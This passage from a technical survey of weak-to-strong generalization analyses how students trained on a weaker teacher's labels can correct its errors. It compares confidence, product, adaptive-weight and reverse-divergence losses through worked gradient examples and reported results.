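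If c is 0.85 and the student is both correct and robust on 80% of the correctly labelled negative reviews, then more than 68% of the wrongly labelled negative reviews have a neighbour among that 80%. Because the student gives neighbours the same answer, it classifies these reviews correctly too, despite their labels. Only the groups of reviews that some possible student would get right need to expand in this way.

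Let α be the share of reviews in one class that the teacher labels wrongly, where α is below one half. Subject to some further limits on the quantities involved, Lang and colleagues prove that the student's true error on that class is at most

[2α/(1 − 2α)] × (share of reviews where the student is not robust) + (share where the student disagrees with the weak labels) + α(1 − 3c/2).

The last term is negative when c is above two thirds, so the bound can be lower than the teacher's error rate. A student that copied the teacher exactly would never disagree with it, but would give opposite answers to many pairs of paraphrases. This lack of robustness would make the first term large. In the basic version of the theorem, robustness requires the student to give the same answer on every neighbour. A more general version allows exceptions but needs a stronger form of expansion.

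To test the theory, Lang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a pretrained text representation, using IMDb film reviews. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. They computed the bounds with a tighter version of the formula, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| True sentiment | Expansion factor c | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement with teacher | Bound on student's error | Student's measured error |
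|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

On negative reviews, expansion was high and the student made less than half as many errors as its teacher. On positive reviews, expansion was much lower, the teacher was wrong a third of the time, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher. Training the same student on the same dataset with the same loss therefore corrected the teacher's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds indicated. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

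This is a small test, with a single dataset and a two-word rule as the teacher. Lang and colleagues also had to estimate expansion with a heuristic, because finding the worst case exactly is computationally intractable. Measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong, so the theory can explain why a student corrected its teacher, but an experimenter without true labels can't use it to check whether a student will.

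### What pretraining contributes

If students avoid their weak teacher's errors because of what they learned in pretraining, the true concept should be present inside the model even when its answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues found some evidence of this on a subset of their language tasks. Linear classifiers trained with true labels on the largest models' final internal representations averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first, then training the linear classifier with true labels, raised accuracy to 78%.

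Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the model's representations. The combination was noticeably more accurate than the naive student's own answers, so some of the damage from the weak labels was in how the student turned its representations into answers. The final linear classifier needed true labels, so the experiment shows that the representations contain the information, but not how to extract it using only weak labels.

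Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined how much pretraining a student needs. As students, they used 154 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Smaller models from the same families, with about 1 billion parameters, labelled which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers froze the students' pretrained weights and trained only a new linear layer, for one pass over the data.

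Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their teachers. Students from later checkpoints did progressively better until the gains levelled off and accuracy began to fluctuate. Success also correlated strongly with how well a linear classifier could predict the correct answer from the pretrained model's features, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. This is partly expected because the students were linear classifiers on frozen features.

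The paper's theory gives a simplified account of the same pattern. It treats the true concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the student as another direction that training can rotate. It represents pretraining as finding the direction in which the data vary most. In this setting, a student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from true labels. If pretraining puts the student close enough to the true direction, training on weak labels can move it closer.

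After T training steps, the expected squared distance between the student and the truth is at most

r^T × D₀ + (1 − r^T) × D∞,

plus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. D₀ is a limit on the starting distance, and r is slightly below 1, so the influence of the starting point fades with training. What remains is the floor D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ². Here δ sets the size of the training steps, G measures the noise in the gradients, and μ measures how strongly the loss for true labels pulls the student towards the truth. The teacher's bias, φ, limits how far the average gradient from weak labels can differ from the one that true labels would give. Smaller steps reduce the first part of the floor but leave the second part unchanged, because it comes from the teacher's systematic errors.

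In simulations, students with a good starting direction quickly outperformed their teacher and then levelled off. With much longer training, their error slowly rose back towards the teacher's, which the formula does not describe. Yao and colleagues proved their results for squared error, so the details may not carry over to cross-entropy. They also acknowledge that in other theories weak-to-strong gains arise without pretraining, for example through strong regularisation. Their evidence supports pretraining as the main source of such gains in language models, but it does not rule out gains without it.

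In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the two-layer student network starts with less specific information. This information identifies a small subspace that contains the feature for a task, but the student has to learn the feature's exact direction from the teacher. Searching only this subspace requires far fewer examples than searching the whole input space. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the input dimension.

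In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, student neurons with a suitable starting point reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is a perfect match) with the target feature. Neurons for a second, related task kept an alignment of almost 1 with their own feature. With ordinary supervised training on direct labels and unrestricted inputs, these neurons drifted towards the target feature and lost what they had learned before.

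The student outperforms its teacher here because it learns the task while keeping abilities that the specialised teacher lacks. But the theorem does not guarantee that the student will match the target feature more accurately than the teacher does, and the teacher's error limits the accuracy it can guarantee. The training procedure also differs from naive fine-tuning, because the student generates its own inputs and the loss rewards correlation with a transformed version of the teacher's output. The result therefore supports the idea that weak labels can bring out pretrained knowledge, but it does not explain how cross-entropy removes errors.

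### What labels alone cannot show

Suppose a teacher's labels are correct for short prompts and wrong for every long one, much like the artificial labels that Burns and colleagues made. Suppose also that there is a second task for which the same labels are all correct, because the rule for long prompts is the reverse of the rule for short ones. Training the same student with the same procedure on these inputs and labels gives the same result for both tasks, apart from random variation between runs, so a student that answers long prompts correctly for one task answers them wrongly for the other.

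Changing the loss cannot remove this limit, because every loss receives the same labels in both cases. A loss that ignored the labels on long prompts would help in the first task but hurt in the second. To correct a consistent error, training needs information that the labels do not contain.

One possibility is that the student's knowledge from pretraining lets it represent the ordinary rule much more readily than one that reverses for long prompts, so it learns the ordinary rule first. This helps only if the rule that is easiest for the student to learn is also the one the experimenter wants. If imitation saliency is high, the student may learn the teacher's errors just as easily. Theoretical work on alignment uses the term "human simulator" for a model that learns to output what a human would say.

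Limits on fitting, such as early stopping or a restricted set of possible students, can prevent the student from learning exceptions. They help when the teacher's errors are harder to learn than the truth. The students trained on labels with errors in the longest prompts learned those errors quickly, which leaves little time to stop training beforehand. Theorems that guarantee improvement when the student disagrees with its teacher also depend on restrictions of this kind.

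The experimenter can also make assumptions about the noise. If errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels of each kind, the majority label is right and averaging recovers it. If the teacher is well calibrated, its less confident labels are more likely to be wrong, but calibration does not identify which of them are wrong.

In the running example, the student's confident "yes" is correct, so a replacement loss that reduces the label's influence on it helps the student keep the right answer. Given the same label, that loss would also help the student keep a confident "yes" on a question whose answer is "no".

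## Adding the student's own predictions to the target

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues keeps cross-entropy but replaces the teacher's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's own current answer. A wrong label therefore has less effect on a student that already has the right answer.

The paper writes the loss as

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", f_w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and at α = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the weak labels. The term weighted by α is a form of self-training, in which a model trains on its own predictions.

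This formula puts the prediction first and the target second, whereas the usual notation, cross-entropy(q, p), puts the label first. Reading the formula the usual way would give reverse cross-entropy, a different loss, and the self-training term would be infinite whenever the student gave any probability to the class it did not choose. The code that Burns and colleagues released confirms that the weak label is the target.

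Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into one. With q for the weak label, p for the student's probability and ŷ for its hardened prediction, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy against the target

q* = (1 − α)q + αŷ,

and the gradient on the student's logit is p − q*. The code treats q* as a constant when it computes this gradient, then calculates a new target at the next step, when the student's predictions have moved.

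### Balancing the two classes

A threshold of 0.5 lets the student minimize the self-training term without learning anything. If the student answers "yes" to every question, its hardened prediction is always 1, and the self-training term is −log p, which falls to 0 as p approaches 1. The weak-label term still penalizes this solution, but at α = 0.75 it has only a quarter of the weight.

The OpenAI team therefore chose a new threshold for each batch (the 32 examples the student trains on in one step), so that exactly half of the hardened predictions were 1 ("yes") and half were 0. If the student gives every example the same probability p, the self-training term is at least 0.69, its value at p = 0.5, so the student has to separate the two halves to lower it further.

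Counting half of the student's predictions as "yes" is right only because Burns and colleagues had balanced the classes in their datasets. For other data, they recommend estimating the share from the teacher's predictions, as their released code does. If the weak labels in a batch give "yes" an average probability of 0.30, the code counts the top 30% of the student's predictions as "yes". A teacher that overestimates how common one class is will therefore distort the threshold.

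Balancing also introduces some errors. A random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 examples of each class, and the count is off by about two on average. Even a student that ranked every example perfectly would therefore have about two wrong hardened predictions per batch. Balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases. It is practical only for classification with a small number of classes.

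### The warm-up

The weight α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Students on the language tasks make two passes over the data, so α reaches its maximum 40% of the way through the first pass.

At the start of fine-tuning, the student has not yet learned the task, so a large α would put its early predictions into the target and train it to repeat them. The warm-up gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels first. The timing may also help because predictions added after the student has learned the general pattern, but before it has learned the teacher's particular errors, can preserve the pattern and make the errors harder to learn.

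The released code follows a different schedule. By default, α rises to only 0.05 during a warm-up over the first 10% of training, then jumps to 0.5. According to the accompanying notes, the code does not use exactly the paper's settings, so an experiment that uses it unchanged tests a slightly different method.

### How the gradient changes

In the running example, the true answer is "yes" and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, both the confident student (p = 0.95) and the hesitant one (p = 0.55) have a hardened prediction of 1. At α = 0.75, the target for both is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 = 0.825.

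| α | Target | Gradient at p = 0.95 | Gradient at p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.125 | −0.275 |

At α = 0.75, the pull on the confident student is less than a fifth of what it was under cross-entropy. The student falls from 0.95 to 0.825 and stops there, so it still answers "yes". The change of loss affects the hesitant student more, because its gradient switches sign. Cross-entropy would have pushed it to "no", but the confidence loss moves it up towards 0.825.

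Whether the student keeps its answer depends on which side of 0.5 the target falls. For a student that answers "yes", the target is above 0.5 when

α > (0.5 − q)/(1 − q).

With q = 0.30, the target exceeds 0.5 only if α is above about 0.29. At α = 0.25, the target is 0.475, so the hesitant student's probability slowly falls below 0.5. Its hardened prediction then flips to 0, which lowers the target to 0.225. From then on, the student's own prediction reinforces the teacher's error.

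A disagreement with the most extreme weak label, a hard "no" (q = 0), sustains itself only if α exceeds 0.5. Above that value, the student's own prediction outweighs any weak label, so every disagreement sustains itself. The largest students in the OpenAI experiments trained with α = 0.75, so they were in this range for most of training.

The loss on this example now has two local minima. At α = 0.75, they are at p = 0.825, where the loss is 0.46, and p = 0.075, where it is 0.27, with a peak between them at p = 0.5. The lower minimum is still on the teacher's side, but gradient descent moves downhill from the student's current prediction and does not cross the peak. The student's answer when α becomes large enough to create both minima therefore determines which one it reaches.

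None of this depends on the true answer, so the loss preserves the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In the earlier example, a calibrated teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 on each of 100 questions, so it always answers "no" and gets 70 right. One student, when α reaches 0.75, answers "yes" to 25 of the 30 questions where that is correct and to 5 of the other 70, so it gets 90 right. A worse student answers "yes" to 10 of the 30 and to 25 of the 70, so it gets 55 right. If each question had its own independent logit, the confidence loss would keep the students at 90 and 55, while cross-entropy would eventually move both to 70.

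The loss therefore helps if the student is right in more than half of its disagreements with the teacher. This is reasonable to expect when a strong model learns from a very weak teacher, but not when the two are about equally good. In a real network, the questions share weights, so learning from one label can still change the student's answer to another question, although the self-training term makes such changes harder.

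With balancing, if more than half of a batch has probabilities above 0.60, the hesitant student's 0.55 falls below the threshold, and its hardened prediction becomes "no" even though its answer is "yes". The target falls to 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and the gradient rises to 0.475, almost twice what it is under cross-entropy. This is much less likely to happen to the confident student. Balancing therefore makes the loss protect answers that rank high in their batch, which are not always the ones above 0.5.

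The self-training term sharpens the label on questions where the student and teacher agree. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the target at α = 0.75 is 0.075, and the pull towards the teacher's less confident prediction falls from 0.25 to 0.025. A student that is rightly more confident than its teacher therefore loses little of that confidence.

### Results on the language tasks

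The confidence loss helped most when the gap between the models was widest. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the teacher had 60% accuracy and the ceiling were 85%, this would raise the student's accuracy from about 66% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, students recovered almost the whole performance gap, even with the smallest teachers.

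Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with naive fine-tuning. The loss also helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. This roughly fits the gradient analysis, since a student that is not much better than its teacher has fewer correct disagreements to protect. However, the largest students also had a larger weight α, so the results do not separate the effect of student size from that of α.

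Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their teachers less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the teachers' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the teacher's labels it was trained on. On a yes/no task, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of its teacher's errors.

The loss also reduced the damage from training too long. For pairs with a large gap, the team compared stopping at the best point according to true labels with stopping according to held-out weak labels. Choosing the stopping point with true labels raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with naive fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. The smaller difference is useful because finding the ideal point requires true labels.

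Some of this gain might have been available without fine-tuning, because very large models can often do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted students with five examples labelled by the weak teacher. For the largest students, this worked about as well as naive fine-tuning or better, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. Their experiments with artificial errors also indicated that the loss can help when the teacher's mistakes are easy to imitate.

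All these gains are from binary classification. For chess puzzles, the team's best method was to train a series of progressively larger students. For reward modelling, it was to fine-tune the models on the text of the responses before training them on comparisons. Later evidence for the confidence loss is also weaker. The research group EleutherAI found only "possible signs" of consistent improvement.

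### Older forms of the idea

The confidence loss has precedents in two fields, one of which is semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training examples have labels. Burns and colleagues relate their loss to conditional entropy minimisation, a prominent technique in that field, for which they cite Grandvalet and Bengio (2004). The technique penalises uncertain predictions, which pushes the model towards a clear answer even on examples without labels.

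The loss also draws on research on noisy labels. When written as cross-entropy against a mixed target, it resembles the bootstrapping methods of Reed and colleagues (2014), which use the model's own predictions to counteract label errors. In the weak-to-strong literature, "bootstrapping" usually refers instead to the stepwise training that worked best on the chess puzzles.

Entropy minimisation is closely related to self-training, because the entropy of the student's prediction p is the cross-entropy of p with itself. If training held the target constant, the gradient would be p − p = 0. Entropy minimisation avoids this by differentiating through the target as well as the prediction, while the confidence loss avoids it by hardening the target to 0 or 1.

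The OpenAI team also tried two direct penalties on uncertainty, the entropy and −(p − 0.5)², which push p away from 0.5. The paper prints the entropy term with its sign reversed, presumably by mistake, since that would push p towards 0.5. The gradients below show how hard each term, with a weight of 1, pushes the two students towards "yes".

| Added term | Gradient at p = 0.95 | Gradient at p = 0.55 |
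|---|---|---|
| Self-training on the hardened prediction | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Entropy | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Squared penalty, −(p − 0.5)² | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Both penalties are nearly flat around p = 0.5, so they barely help the hesitant student. The entropy term would need a weight of about 5 to cancel the weak label's gradient of 0.25. The self-training term, by contrast, has its largest gradient for this kind of student, whose answer the weak label is most likely to change.

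This may be one reason the penalties performed less well. They helped in early experiments with linear classifiers but were generally worse than the confidence loss when the team fine-tuned whole models. They also gave negative results when the classes were very unbalanced or when the team left out the balancing step. Like self-training with a fixed threshold, an entropy penalty is lowest when the student is certain of every answer, even if all those answers are the same.

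### Multiplying the two predictions

The product loss combines the teacher's and student's predictions by multiplying them. For each class, it multiplies the two probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. On a yes/no question, the target is

q* = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Training treats the target as a constant, as in the confidence loss. For the confident student in the running example, the target is 0.285/0.320 = 0.89 and the gradient is 0.06. For the hesitant student, the target is 0.34 and the gradient is 0.21. The product loss therefore barely changes a student that is sure of its answer, whereas cross-entropy changes the confident student more than the hesitant one.

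However, the product loss only delays imitation on this example. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the target's logit is the student's logit plus the teacher's. Because the teacher's logit is −0.85, the target is always below the student's prediction. If the student trained on this one label for long enough, it would switch to "no" and become increasingly certain of it. Unlike the confidence loss, the product loss has no point above 0.5 at which the student's disagreement becomes stable.

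In preliminary experiments, the product loss consistently beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the confidence loss. The team also tried the geometric mean of the two probabilities and saw no improvement. The geometric mean averages the logits instead of adding them, so the student stops changing only when its probability equals the teacher's. Cross-entropy is also lowest at that point, which may explain the lack of improvement.

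The product loss has the practical advantage that its target depends on a single example rather than on a threshold computed from the whole batch. Burns and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be adapted to generated text. The self-training term of the confidence loss can be added to objectives other than standard cross-entropy, including reverse cross-entropy.

### An adaptive weight for vision models

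A fixed α gives the student's prediction the same weight on every example, whether the student is certain or guessing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight β(x) that varies from image to image:

β(x) = exp(CE(f, f̂)) / [exp(CE(f, f̂)) + exp(CE(f, f̂_w))],

where f̂ is the student's hardened prediction and f̂_w is the teacher's. The loss is otherwise the same, with β(x) in place of α. The stated rationale is that a student whose soft prediction is close to its hard one is confident, and that the loss should then rely more on the student.

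The printed formula does the opposite. Let s be the student's probability for its own top class and w its probability for the teacher's top class. Cross-entropy against a hard label is −log s or −log w, so the exponentials are 1/s and 1/w, and the formula simplifies to

β = w/(s + w).

Since s is at least w, β is at most 0.5. It equals 0.5 when the student and teacher choose the same class, and it shrinks as the student disagrees more confidently. On a yes/no question where the two disagree, β is 1 − s. In the running example, the confident student's prediction gets a weight of 0.05, while the hesitant student's gets 0.45.

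If training treats β as a constant, the gradient is 0.615 for the confident student, only slightly below the 0.65 of cross-entropy, and −0.065 for the hesitant one. Both students would settle at a probability of 1/(2 − q), or about 0.59, so they would still answer "yes", but only by a small margin. Changing the sign of both exponents would turn the weight into s/(s + w), which does grow with the student's confidence. The confident student's prediction would then have a weight of 0.95, and the gradient would be −0.015.

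Guo and colleagues report that the share of images with β = 0.5 increased during training, and they interpret this as the student coming to agree with the teacher's correct classifications. Both versions of the formula give 0.5 whenever the two models agree, so this observation does not show which version they used in the experiments.

The experiments that best match the weak-to-strong setup trained students on the teacher's predictions alone. The table gives percent accuracy for some of these experiments. Here, distillation means training on the teacher's soft labels without a self-training term. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain images of everyday objects and animals, and iNaturalist photographs of species. The ViT-B student was pretrained on images without labels.

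| Dataset and student | Teacher | Distillation | Fixed α | Adaptive β | Student on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
| iNaturalist, ViT-B | 67.42 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 | 75.28 |

The adaptive loss performed best every time, but usually by a small margin. On ImageNet, its PGR was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the fixed weight and 0.62 for distillation. For the five pairs of models compared this way on CIFAR-100, it beat the fixed weight by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or 20 to 40 of the 10,000 test images. These figures are averages of three runs.

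The claim in the paper's abstract that the method outperforms fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets holds only for experiments in which the student also trained on true labels. Without true labels, every student remained below its ceiling. Even when the student had true labels, ordinary distillation from a weak teacher could lower its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet50 student fell from 80.43% to 78.64% when it had to match a much weaker teacher as well as the true labels. It reached 80.75% with the fixed confidence loss and 80.98% with the adaptive one.

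A practical argument for the adaptive version is that it avoids having to choose α, which is hard without true labels. Accuracy changed more when Guo and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 than when they varied the temperature in their own loss from 0.1 to 8. Researchers have since used both losses as baselines for new methods, for instance in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which applies them to images and text.

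A fixed α did less well in tests with deliberately corrupted labels. In one version, the researchers imitated systematic mistakes by replacing labels with those of similar classes, such as "automobile" for "truck". On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, the fixed confidence loss reached 92.60% accuracy, compared with 93.54% for distillation and 93.69% for a student trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, it reached 74.99%, compared with 75.49% for distillation. With random errors, it did worse than distillation on CIFAR-10 but better on CIFAR-100. The adaptive loss matched or slightly beat the student trained without a teacher in all four tests. The fixed loss probably did poorly on systematic errors because the student had begun to learn them too, so its own predictions reinforced them.

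## Reversing the direction of the divergence

The confidence loss keeps the form of cross-entropy and changes the label. Reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy keep the teacher's soft label and swap the places of teacher and student in the formula. With p for the student's probability of "yes" and q for the teacher's, the two losses are

reverse KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

reverse cross-entropy = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

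Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction. The student's entropy changes during training, so the two losses have different gradients. Cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient because they differ only by the teacher's entropy, which stays fixed.

In the running example, where the true answer is "yes" and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.30, reverse KL is 0.96 for the confident student (p = 0.95) and 0.13 for the hesitant one (p = 0.55). Reverse cross-entropy is 1.16 and 0.82, respectively.

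### The argument for reverse KL

Yao and colleagues argued for reversing the divergence in the same 2025 paper that contains their cat photograph example. They objected that forward KL requires the student to keep some probability on every class to which the teacher assigns any.

In reverse KL, the student's own probability multiplies each term, so the penalty for dropping a class is small. Suppose a teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a student gives the first a probability of 1. The forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL is only −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Reverse KL heavily penalises putting probability on a class to which the teacher gives almost none. Forward KL is usually called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

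Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference between forward and reverse KL by fitting a single bell curve to a teacher's distribution with one main peak and some smaller ones. Forward KL stretches the curve over all the peaks, while reverse KL places it on the main one. A weak teacher's small peaks may be mostly noise, so they argue that the student should concentrate on the teacher's high-confidence predictions.

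### Two losses with the same minimum

The bell curve ends up in different places under the two divergences because it cannot match the shape of the teacher's distribution. A classifier, by contrast, can output any set of probabilities for a single input, and both divergences are zero only when those probabilities equal the teacher's. If the student in the running example could set its answer to each question separately and trained for long enough, it would give "yes" a probability of 0.30 under either loss.

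Yao and colleagues' experiments also differ from the illustration because all their tasks are binary. One number describes the teacher's whole distribution on a yes/no question, so there are no minor classes for the student to ignore.

Theory gives little reason to expect the two directions to differ at the end of training. Yao and colleagues derive general bounds on the student's error that have the same form for both, although they also prove that reverse KL guarantees an improvement over the teacher under stronger assumptions. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) similarly concludes that, for a broad class of losses that includes both directions, too much optimisation drives the student towards its weak teacher. In the synthetic experiments of *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, forward and reverse KL gave very similar results.

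If reverse KL helps, it must be because the student cannot fit every label separately or because training stops before the student reaches the minimum of the loss.

### When the student must treat questions alike

Suppose a student cannot tell four questions apart and has to give them all the same probability of "yes". The teacher's labels are 0.30 on three of them and 0.99 on the fourth. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, use a general result about divergences that gives the best shared probability for each direction. Under forward KL, it is the average of the labels, here 0.47, so the student answers "no" to all four questions. Under reverse KL, it is the probability whose logit is the average of the labels' logits, here 0.63, so the student answers "yes" to all four.

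The idea of concentrating on what the teacher is sure of has a counterpart in binary tasks. Logits grow without limit in magnitude as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so one very confident label can outweigh several doubtful ones. This helps only if the teacher's high confidence is reliable, because one confident but wrong label can also outweigh several correct labels that the teacher was less sure of.

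When the labels are less extreme, the two directions give nearly the same result. In the earlier example of ten similar questions, nine labeled 0.80 and one labeled 0.30, the shared probability is 0.75 under forward KL and 0.76 under reverse KL.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that when a student lacks the capacity to match its teacher, reverse KL makes it more certain than the teacher only until the gap between them gets too large. In the limit, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and makes the student less certain. In the paper's toy experiments, this drop in certainty happened only with many different contexts or a teacher with very diverse output. A large model learning from a small one is unlikely to lack that capacity, and is more likely to be limited by short training on a few thousand examples.

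### A gradient that fades with confidence

Differentiating the two reversed losses with respect to p gives z_student − z_teacher for reverse KL and −z_teacher for reverse cross-entropy, where z is the logit of each model's probability. The slope of p with respect to the student's logit is p(1 − p), so the gradients on that logit are

- p(1 − p)(z_student − z_teacher) for reverse KL;
- −p(1 − p) z_teacher for reverse cross-entropy.

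Like squared error and unlike cross-entropy, the reversed losses have a factor of p(1 − p) in their gradients, so the gradients shrink when the student is nearly certain.

In the running example, the teacher's logit is −0.85. The table also shows how many training steps the confident student takes to switch its answer to "no" if each step subtracts exactly the gradient from its logit.

| Loss | Gradient at p = 0.95 | Gradient at p = 0.55 | Steps until the confident student answers "no" | Final probability of "yes" |
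|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.65 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Reverse KL | 0.18 | 0.26 | 11 | 0.30 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.04 | 0.21 | 31 | 0 |

The hesitant student switches after a single step under all three losses. Reversing the loss therefore does almost nothing for a student that is right but unsure, whereas the confidence loss with a large enough weight reverses that student's gradient. Under the reversed losses, a student that has become confident in the right answer keeps it for longer, and may keep it permanently with early stopping or a single pass over the data.

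These formulas do not include the true answer, so a confident student is just as hard to correct when it is wrong. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the teacher correctly gives 0.05, the gradient is 0.90 with cross-entropy, 0.28 with reverse KL and 0.14 with reverse cross-entropy. Like the confidence loss, reversing the direction helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher.

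At the start of fine-tuning, the student's predictions are often close to 0.5 on every question, and both reversed losses then push its logit towards the label with a force equal to a quarter of the teacher's logit. For doubtful labels, this is almost the same as under cross-entropy. A label of 0.55 pulls with a force of about 0.05 under all three losses, but a label of 0.99 pulls with a force of 0.49 under cross-entropy and 1.15 under the reversed losses. Early in training, the reversed losses therefore give confident labels more influence relative to doubtful ones than cross-entropy does, and the student learns first from the examples its teacher is most certain about.

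In text distillation, reverse KL often performs better than forward KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) attributes this to differences in how the two losses behave during optimisation when the vocabulary is very large and the student is much smaller than the teacher. It argues that the contrast between covering and seeking modes does not fully explain the result.

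### Reverse cross-entropy as label hardening

Reverse cross-entropy has a different minimum from the other losses. In the running example, it equals 0.36 + 0.85p, a straight line that is lowest at p = 0. A student that can fit each label separately ends up certain of the teacher's top class, whether the teacher gave that class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Ordinary cross-entropy on hardened labels leads to the same result.

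The extra certainty comes from the entropy term, since reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL plus an entropy penalty of weight 1. The term's gradient is −0.14 for the confident student and −0.05 for the hesitant one, the same as that of the entropy penalty Burns and colleagues tried alongside their confidence loss. Adding these values to the reverse KL gradients of 0.18 and 0.26 gives the 0.04 and 0.21 in the table.

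Reverse cross-entropy differs from plain hardening in two ways. First, its gradient shrinks as the student becomes confident. For the confident student, a hardened "no" produces a gradient of magnitude 0.95 under ordinary cross-entropy, more than 20 times that of reverse cross-entropy on the soft label. Second, the teacher's confidence still affects how much each label counts. On the four questions that the student cannot tell apart, hardening gives three "no" labels and one "yes", so ordinary cross-entropy leads to a shared probability of 0.25 for "yes". Reverse cross-entropy adds up the soft labels' logits, and the one very confident "yes" outweighs the other three labels, so the student becomes certain of "yes".

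Xu and colleagues prove that, for binary tasks, moving every label the same fraction of the way towards 0.5 does not change which student has the lowest reverse cross-entropy. They treat the original labels as nearly certain in the proof, and the result can fail for soft labels of unequal confidence. Moving the four labels halfway to 0.5 turns them into three of 0.40 and one of about 0.75. The sum of their logits is then slightly negative, so a student that must give all four questions the same answer becomes certain of "no" instead of "yes".

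Determining whether reverse cross-entropy helps because of its end point or its gradient requires comparing it with forward cross-entropy on hardened labels. Yao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues leave this control out of their main comparisons, so any advantage they report for reverse cross-entropy could come partly from hardening, which doesn't require a new loss.

Neither reversed loss works directly on hard labels. If the label is "no" with certainty, both formulas contain the logarithm of zero, so both losses are infinite for any student that gives "yes" some probability. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) uses a common solution and replaces log 0 with a constant.

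Another option is to clip the label, but the clipping point then determines the size of the gradient. Changing a hard "no" to a 0.01 probability of "yes" gives reverse cross-entropy a gradient of 0.22 for the confident student and 1.14 for the hesitant one. Clipping at 0.0001 doubles both. With hard labels, the clipping point is in effect another training setting that the experimenter has to choose without true labels.

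### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Yao and colleagues compared standard cross-entropy, forward KL and the two reversed losses on reward modelling, the task family where naive fine-tuning had recovered the least in the OpenAI experiments. The students learned to pick the more harmless of two responses on the CAI-Harmless dataset and the more helpful one on a subset of HH-RLHF. Each dataset provided 4,000 comparisons with true labels, 4,000 for the teacher to label and 4,000 for testing.

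The models came from the GPT-2 family, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and the Pythia family, with up to 1 billion. The researchers trained every student for a single pass over the data and averaged its accuracy over three random seeds.

The team tested six pairs of GPT-2 teachers and students on each dataset. Reverse KL produced better students than forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy equalled or beat standard cross-entropy in 10. The Pythia models showed similar trends. In 2 of the 12 GPT-2 settings, however, students trained with the reversed losses did not outperform their teachers.

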